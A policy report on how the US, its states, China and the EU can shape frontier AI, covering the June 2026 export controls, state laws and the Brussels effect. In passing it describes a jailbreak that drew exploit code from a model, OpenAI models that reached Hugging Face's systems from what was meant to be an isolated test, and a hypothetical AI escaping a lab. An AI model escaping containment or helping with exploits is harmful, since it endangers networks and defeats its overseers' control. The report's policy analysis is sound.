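# Which jurisdictions can shape frontier AI development and prepare societies for AGI

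## What it means to shape frontier AI and to be ready for AGI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever product is built on it. Most GPAI models are far less capable than frontier models. A small number of companies in the United States and China make the frontier models, but people in nearly every country use them and live with their effects.

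A government outside those two countries therefore has to ask whether it can influence how the companies build their models, and whether it can prepare its own society for what those models may become. The usual reference point is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for the research institute RAND Europe by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The report says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, but acknowledges that some researchers reject the term. A government may have little influence over the companies and still prepare well, so the two questions need separate answers.

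### Who trains frontier models

As of November 2026, American companies hold the top places in frontier AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but finds it a step back in usefulness. Google and Meta also rank ahead of the Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

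China's developers include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest Chinese model on the index that Tom's Hardware uses, with 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China lags by six and a half months, while Tom's Hardware estimates up to nine.

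Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The total is lower when counted by where the chips end up. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The totals probably differ in part because American companies own data centres in third countries.

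A developer state is the home state of a company that trains frontier models, at present the United States or China. Every other jurisdiction is a non-developer state. Woodward and Rogoyski use the terms "producer" and "dependent" states to mean much the same. A developer state can give a frontier company orders directly, while other jurisdictions need leverage, which is the ability to make a developer or its government act differently by imposing a burden or withholding a benefit.

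### Britain, France and Canada

Three countries are hard to classify without an explicit test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, regional influence or regulatory activity to count. A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model with at least 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Operations are the individual arithmetic steps of a training run, and the threshold comes from Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues rely on published third-party estimates of each model's total.

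Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release their own GPAI models, but both companies fall below the line on estimated compute. In late 2025 Negele and colleagues put Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models. Mistral's strongest model scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 88 per cent for Anthropic's best at the time. France and Canada can still regulate, tax and inspect a company at the point where it makes a model, but they cannot do this for a frontier model.

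Google DeepMind works in the United Kingdom but belongs to an American company. Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom among the non-developers, which is correct only if "developer" means the parent company. If it means the laboratory itself, the United Kingdom joins the United States and China as a developer. For most purposes the parent seems the better choice, since it can overrule its subsidiary on budgets and releases and answers to the US government. But calling the United Kingdom a non-developer somewhat understates its influence. Parliament could legislate for research on British soil, and Google would then have to comply, bargain or move the work. How much influence this gives the United Kingdom depends on how easily the staff would move.

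The compute threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, but the frontier keeps moving. Training costs for frontier models have grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, by the figure Negele and colleagues cite, so a company could cross the threshold while falling further behind. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, above which it presumes that a GPAI model carries "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. France or Canada might well meet a criterion set at that level.

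Efficient research may also compensate for limited compute. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that her company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research instead (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Dylan Patel, founder of the hardware analysis firm SemiAnalysis, thinks a very talented small team made up for much of the shortfall (The Decoder, *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to*). A laboratory in Paris or Toronto that managed the same could approach the frontier while staying under the line.

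But Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in a British and American government test in July 2026, described by Woodward and Rogoyski. The test used a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability. So compute remains a usable but rough proxy.

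France and China are harder to separate. China's best models now trail the best American ones by something like six to nine months, which overlaps with Mistral's lag a year earlier, so it would be hard to justify classing China but not France as a developer state on lag alone. The clearer difference is that China produces more notable models. Negele and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe, with Google DeepMind left out of the European figure. The classification rests partly on a judgement about which countries can keep producing near-frontier models, and a strong year for one European company could change it.

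### From a law to a different model

To say that a government shaped frontier AI is to claim that four things happened in order:

1. The government acted, for instance by passing a law, refusing a licence or offering a test.
2. The act changed a developer's incentives or its options.
3. The developer trained or released a model differently.
4. The outcome differed from what would have happened anyway.

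A case from June 2026 shows the sequence clearly. The US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. The order changed what the company could lawfully do, and the company is very unlikely to have withdrawn both models worldwide without it. That does not establish whether the order made anyone safer from cyberattack. A claim of influence can therefore be right or wrong only if the outcome is specified, such as the models' release or people's safety from cyberattack.

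A non-developer state has more ways to fail. The company may leave the market, or pay the fine and carry on. It may write extra documents for that market without changing the model, which is easy when compliance has high divisibility, meaning that a firm can easily follow a rule in one place and ignore it in others. Or it may do exactly what the law requires because it had already planned to. That last failure is the hardest to spot because it looks like perfect compliance. The risk of failure also compounds across the steps. If, for illustration, each of the three steps remaining after a law has passed has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence succeeds about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

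### Rules on development, rules on deployment

Development rules govern what a company does before it releases a model, including how it chooses training data, tunes the model for safety, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Once the model is finished, deployment rules determine, among other things, who may sell it, for which uses, and who must report any harm it causes.

Schwab and colleagues give an example of why one cannot simply replace the other. Whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and the imagery can appear anywhere the model is available. A country can prosecute the person who makes it, but every product built on that model inherits the capability, and only the developer can do much about that.

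Developer states can write both kinds of rule directly. Other governments mostly write deployment rules, because they have jurisdiction over the shops, hospitals, banks and platforms that use the models but not over the developers.

A market-entry rule, which sets a condition that a product must meet before anyone may sell it in a territory, can act as both. It formally concerns deployment, but meeting the condition may require work during development. For example, a rule might require proof that the developer tested its model before release for the ability to help build a biological weapon, and fixed any problems it found. Unless the company wants to maintain two versions of an expensive model, buyers in every other country get the changed version too. If the rule requires only a label, a filter on local accounts or a set of documents, the company can comply in one market and train exactly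 as before. Classifying such a rule therefore depends on what would satisfy it and how much a separate version would cost.

Even a demanding market-entry rule has a gap, because it applies only when a company wants to sell. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI took to be an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski use the incident, which involved no sale, to argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies run and contain their models.

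### Readiness takes a shorter path

Societal readiness is a society's ability to foresee, withstand and adapt to the effects of AGI, wherever it is built. Laws can improve readiness in fewer steps than they can shape frontier AI, because no company in California or Beijing has to change its decisions. A government gets institutions, firms or households at home to change what they do, so that people there fare better when the effects of AI arrive than they would have otherwise. But estimating what would have happened without the law is no easier.

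In cybersecurity, for example, AI systems now carry out much of the work in some attacks, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A rule that got hospitals to patch their systems would help whether the attacker used an American or a Chinese model.

Negele and colleagues use a broader definition, counting a government as prepared for AGI if it can follow what frontier systems can do, if it holds a strong position and some leverage in the AI supply chain, and if its policies are coherent, funded and adaptable. Following the technology is plainly part of readiness, because a labour ministry needs to know which sectors AI is likely to automate first. There is a case for including leverage too, since a country with no bargaining power may lose access to models that its economy has come to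 depend on, and domestic planning cannot restore that access. But including leverage makes a country without laboratories, chips or a large market look unprepared almost by definition, however good its unemployment insurance and emergency planning. The broader definition would therefore settle in advance whether law in such a country can help, a question the narrower definition leaves open.

### The 2022 debate about the EU

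People worried about AGI were debating which jurisdictions could shape it before most governments were. In early 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, listed arguments for and against the EU's relevance to AGI governance without weighing them. The first argument in favor was the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms apply them everywhere or other governments copy them. The post also noted that the EU was making its decisions at the time, and that legal definitions tend to stick once written. The arguments against were that the EU had a weak industry (10 of 74 known AGI projects), that it lacked military research on the American scale, and that the law might not have time to have much effect if AGI came within about five years.

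A related post, *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, groups the ways EU law might matter by where the AI is built. EU law might affect AI built elsewhere through the Brussels effect, through imitation for other reasons, by shifting norms, or by giving other governments a trial run to learn from. It might also affect AI built in the EU, which would matter if a European company led the field, ran close behind the leader, or was one of perhaps three to ten developers that counted. The post concluded that influence on AI built elsewhere was the right focus, and that judgement has held up given where frontier AI is being built in 2026. Imitation is an indirect route, since a second government has to act before any developer is affected, but it does not require a big market. The post repeats, as hearsay, a claim that Singapore could matter because China often copies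 its laws.

A commenter on the original list made the most useful correction, separating the relevance of EU policy to the course of AI from the value of working in EU policymaking. Evidence that EU policy is relevant to AI is also a reason to work in it, but some reasons to work in it, such as the EU's role in making animal welfare law, have no bearing on AI. The author agreed and changed the title. The same commenter noticed that the post wrongly counted one argument against the EU's relevance, namely that EU rules would slow American laboratories more than Chinese ones. A jurisdiction that could tilt the race between two superpowers would be highly relevant, even if its influence did harm.

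## What the United States, its states and China can require of developers

A developer state has authority over the company itself, including its staff, offices, data centres and bank accounts. It can therefore impose requirements even on a company that sells nothing.

That authority lets a home government demand information about a model while the company is still training it. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With suitable legislation, a home government can also send inspectors into a laboratory or stop a training run. It can control exports, which for an AI model may mean deciding which foreigners can use it. It can also regulate models that a company keeps for its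 own use. For example, American law could apply to how OpenAI ran the test in which its models reached Hugging Face's systems.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about both.

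Fortune (2026) describes the letter as a ban on use by foreign nationals, but the operative sentence, quoted in News Times (2026), imposed a licensing requirement. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone.

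Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a way for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

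The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why Fable 5 or Mythos 5 met either test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company understood the reason to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By 30 June Anthropic had traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export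 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives much the same explanation, based on press reports. The explanation is probably right, but it comes from the company and the press, and the order contained no technical finding.

It is more doubtful whether the jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit code. If so, the order did not stop an attacker from getting the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result, though other researchers could check it fairly easily.

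The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the letter that Tech Policy Press quotes. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick attributed the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

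Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's outputs. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company then promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

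For 19 days, the order therefore changed who could use the models. It also changed the safeguards around Fable 5, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company retrained the underlying model. The most forceful American intervention in frontier AI so far affected deployment, except that for two weeks Anthropic's foreign staff could not lawfully use the company's best models in their own work. A longer restriction of that kind could considerably slow development at any laboratory that recruits worldwide.

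OpenAI appears from its own account to have restricted a model without receiving such a letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the government requested this limit and that OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials were also approving access customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to it as a long-term default. But Fable 5 was still off the market that day, which very likely influenced OpenAI's response to the request.

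### Whether the controls were lawful

The law is unclear on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A user of Fable 5, however, sends questions and gets answers without ever receiving the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

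Harvard Law Review suggests that the government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access would then transfer some of the technology itself. But the regulations do not treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The order also covered a Canadian paralegal, which does not fit a provision about military intelligence in named countries.

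An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked the Commerce Department for the legal basis for the controls, its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

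None of this helped Anthropic on 12 June. Wilful violations of export law can bring a prison sentence of up to 20 years, so a company will normally obey first and argue afterwards. A home government can therefore make a company comply for some weeks on a legal theory that might fail in court. It is much less clear that the government could run a permanent licensing system on the same basis.

### Voluntary federal measures

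Under its standing arrangements, the federal government asks far less of developers. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Developers can use it to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. That limit applies only to the scheme, so Lutnick could still use export law.

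The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). They sought the change even though companies could decline to join the scheme.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could be useful, since an auditor may find problems that a company would not disclose. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that dismisses its auditor faces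 embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval rather than a legal penalty.

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an official had confirmed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was conducting an industry-wide inquiry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue those that mislead the public, for example about how they test their models. It does not license models, and it cannot sue a company for deception over large risks that the company has openly disclosed.

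As of 2 December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Binding US rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

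Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, so SB 53 covers some systems that outsiders cannot buy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

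SB 53 does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The law works mainly by making companies' promises public and penalizing companies that break them, which should discourage a developer from quietly dropping a safeguard when a competitor gets ahead.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits. This addresses a weakness in California's approach, under which the state mostly has to take the developer's word that it followed its framework.

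Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, developers that had their models certified by state-approved private bodies would gain a defence if someone sued over harm a model had caused. This could bring in expertise that a state agency cannot afford to hire. But developers would choose their certifier, and certifiers competing for a handful of large clients have a reason to be lenient. A strong defence could also defeat injured people's lawsuits, which now give companies a reason to be careful.

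### Can a state set a national floor?

In practice, one state can set a minimum level of disclosure for the whole country. People in Ohio can read a framework published for California, and an incident report concerns the same model that people use in every other state. A developer that trains one model for all states gains almost nothing by keeping separate safety procedures for each. California also has jurisdiction over most of the leading American developers because they are based there. New York and Illinois rely more on their power to regulate sales in their markets, but the Supreme Court has given states considerable freedom to do this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states.

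Federal pressure could still weaken the minimum requirements set by state laws, and Congress could remove them by passing a law that pre-empts (overrides) state law. Congress has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withholding some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

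The group has a strong case, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But pressure can block or weaken state laws without a court ruling. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower, weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

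The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It also applies above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Trahan proposed a different clause in November. Her "floor preemption" would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people better than the federal act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

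Industry groups object that companies would still face many different rules under such a floor. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of strict states. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, so the complaint has some basis for AI products in general. It is a weak objection to laws that start at 10^26 training operations, because no small business trains a model that large. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, says "three years is a lifetime in AI" and opposes even a temporary freeze on state law.

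Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A statute that protects stronger state laws therefore needs substantial Republican support or the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove those laws. For now, the minimum requirements for developers are those that California, New York and Illinois can enforce.

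### What China requires

China controls frontier models mainly by requiring developers to get permission before launching them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can test the model before they accept the filing. A provider cannot lawfully launch until the filing is complete, so the requirement works much like a licence.

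A technical standard from February 2024 indicates what the test involves. It lists 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Before using a source of training data, the provider must sample it and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.

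These requirements affect more of the development process than anything the US federal government now imposes. A Chinese developer has to choose its data and tune its model with the filing in mind, while the US federal government requires no comparable evidence from American developers before release. This is evidence against the view that China lets its companies do as they like in order to win a race.

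The rules do much less about the most severe risks. The 2024 standard urges providers to watch for systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but its numerical tests measure none of these abilities. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control in more detail, but it is only guidance. The filing rule also depends on a service's public reach and has no compute threshold, so a modest chatbot can face the same test as Moonshot's best model.

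China's Interim Measures expressly exclude research and development that does not serve the public, so they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. California's rule is broader on this point because it covers risks from internal use. Chinese officials could still learn a great deal about an unreleased model through the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. They could perhaps also stop its transfer abroad through export controls, which have covered some recommendation algorithms since 2020. Outsiders rarely see such interventions, so it is hard to tell how often severe risks prompt them.

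Publishing a model's weights weakens this control because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The Chinese government can punish these companies and block their services at home, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The American government could switch off Fable 5 within hours only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself.

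### The US–China dialogue

Neither U.S. nor Chinese rules bind companies in the other country, so both governments have a reason to talk. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China's State Council to "AI". In both, the governments promise to exchange "views on risks and benefits" and say the next meeting will be in November.

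By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also described a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi again, and that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

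A warning channel would be valuable if, say, an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, because Beijing might otherwise take it for a deliberate attack. The channel would not make laboratories in either country more careful beforehand. The exchange on testing could eventually make them more careful, if officials came to trust the same tests and then required them at home. Neither of the September statements commits a government to require anything of developers.

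### What restrains the developer states

Only Washington and Beijing can order a frontier developer to stop, but both have reasons to hold back. A government that is unwilling or unable to use a power has little influence over the outcome, so it doesn't follow from powers like these that only Washington and Beijing matter.

Rivalry is one reason the United States may limit what it requires of developers. The June executive order attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". When the Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos 5, its spokesman said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI" (Fortune, 2026). Still, competition does not seem to rule out all restraint, since the government pulled the country's leading model from the world market three days after its release.

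Rivalry seems to affect which dangers officials act on. Export controls deal with foreigners who might misuse a model, but not with an American who misuses it or a company that loses control of a system in its own data centre. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with an adversary may therefore use its strongest power on only some of the risks.

The American government also depends on the companies. Mythos 5 can help find and repair weaknesses in power grids and banks, and the first organisations to regain access to it in June were American ones that run and defend such infrastructure. Each additional agency that relies on a model makes the next shutdown more disruptive for the government that orders it. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for government research, which will probably improve the testing, but officials will then examine the company partly with resources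 it provides.

Expertise may be the tightest limit. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the June order divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies instead of giving the central role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tested frontier models. The NSA and its partners know a great deal about cyberattacks, but not about every danger a frontier model might pose.

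Even within cybersecurity, the government had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before it should act. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, and the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first if Anthropic's tests are correct. But the companies writing the measure could have their own models taken off the market under it, and officials would need considerable expertise to notice if the companies had set the threshold too high.

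## How rules for a large market can reach models built abroad

A government that hosts no frontier developer has to influence AI models through the conditions it sets for selling them in its market. If a company must change its product to meet those conditions, and making one version is cheaper than making two, it may sell the changed version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, after the city where EU officials draft many of these rules.

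Bradford describes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, companies choose to apply EU rules in countries whose law does not require it. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, produced both. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), the GDPR also inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's of 2020.

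The de facto form matters more for frontier AI. If Peru copies an EU rule, a developer in San Francisco has no reason to change its model unless it wants to keep selling in Peru. Copying helps mainly by enlarging the market that a company would lose if it refused to comply.

### The five conditions

According to Bradford, companies will follow one market's rule in other countries too if the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rule is stricter than those elsewhere, its targets cannot avoid it by moving, and it is hard to make different versions of the product for different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung made the first full attempt to apply these conditions to AI, when the AI Act was still a draft and GPT-3 was a leading model.

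The larger a market is, the more a company loses by leaving it. Whether the company applies that market's rules worldwide depends more on the market's share of its sales than on the market's absolute size, because a company that sells mostly elsewhere can spread the cost of a second version of its product over those other sales. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up 15 to 22 per cent of the world AI market, based on its share of AI spending, software sales and world GDP. Those estimates are about five years old and cover all kinds of AI. The share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue that now comes from Europe does not appear to be public.

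A market's rules also spread abroad only if the companies they cover sell in several regions. EU chemical rules spread because chemical firms sell worldwide, while EU rules on metals did not, because that industry is mostly regional. Frontier AI looks much more like the chemical industry in this respect.

**Regulatory capacity.** A regulator needs expertise to write rules that companies can follow, and staff and legal powers to punish companies that break them. The EU has a good general record on expertise, but an early draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible. Its enforcement has been less consistent. Most of the big technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98 per cent of the major GDPR cases referred to the Irish regulator were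 still unresolved.

*Europe's regulatory double bind*, a commentary in World Commerce Review, makes a similar complaint about AI. Member states have not yet designated most of the bodies meant to assess AI products, so the tests will probably come from the United States. Those bodies assess particular products, such as medical devices, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. But the worry applies to frontier models too, because a regulator that borrows its tests from developers will tend to require what they already do.

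A rule has to demand more than other countries' rules in at least one respect, or companies have nothing to change. Siegmann and Anderljung correctly expected the United States to regulate AI less strictly than the EU at the federal level, but they anticipated California's rules less well. A developer that already publishes a safety framework under SB 53 has less to change when the EU asks for one, so California now has some of the influence the EU might have had.

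The EU has also softened its own position. *The Washington Effect*, an article from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, describes European leaders calling for a pause in the AI Act because they feared falling further behind the United States. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone the duties on many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, until December 2027, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

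Strict rules alone have little effect on products sold in other countries. China's filing rules are stricter than American federal law, but Western companies have rarely applied Chinese standards elsewhere, because those that sell in China usually sell a separate product there.

A rule on sales applies wherever the customers are, so a developer that sells to Europeans can't escape a European rule by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco. Siegmann and Anderljung compare consumers to restaurant customers, who don't emigrate when eating out becomes more expensive. Business customers are more mobile. A bank in Frankfurt could perhaps run some of its AI work through its New York office, though only a very costly rule would make that worthwhile.

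Developers can avoid rules on research by moving the research elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that researchers would leave if the EU regulated experiments as well as products. This is the main reason for a state without frontier developers to regulate at the point of sale, even when it cares about what happens during training.

Siegmann and Anderljung explain non-divisibility with the idea of a fork, the point in production at which the version for one market separates from the rest. A developer chooses data, trains a model on it, tunes the model, tests it and builds an interface. A rule that requires different training data causes an early fork, and the company has to pay for much of the process twice, whereas a rule that requires only a notice that the user is talking to a machine causes a fork at the end, which costs almost nothing. Tesla forked late when the EU tightened its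 rules on driver assistance in 2018, using a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

### What a developer would choose

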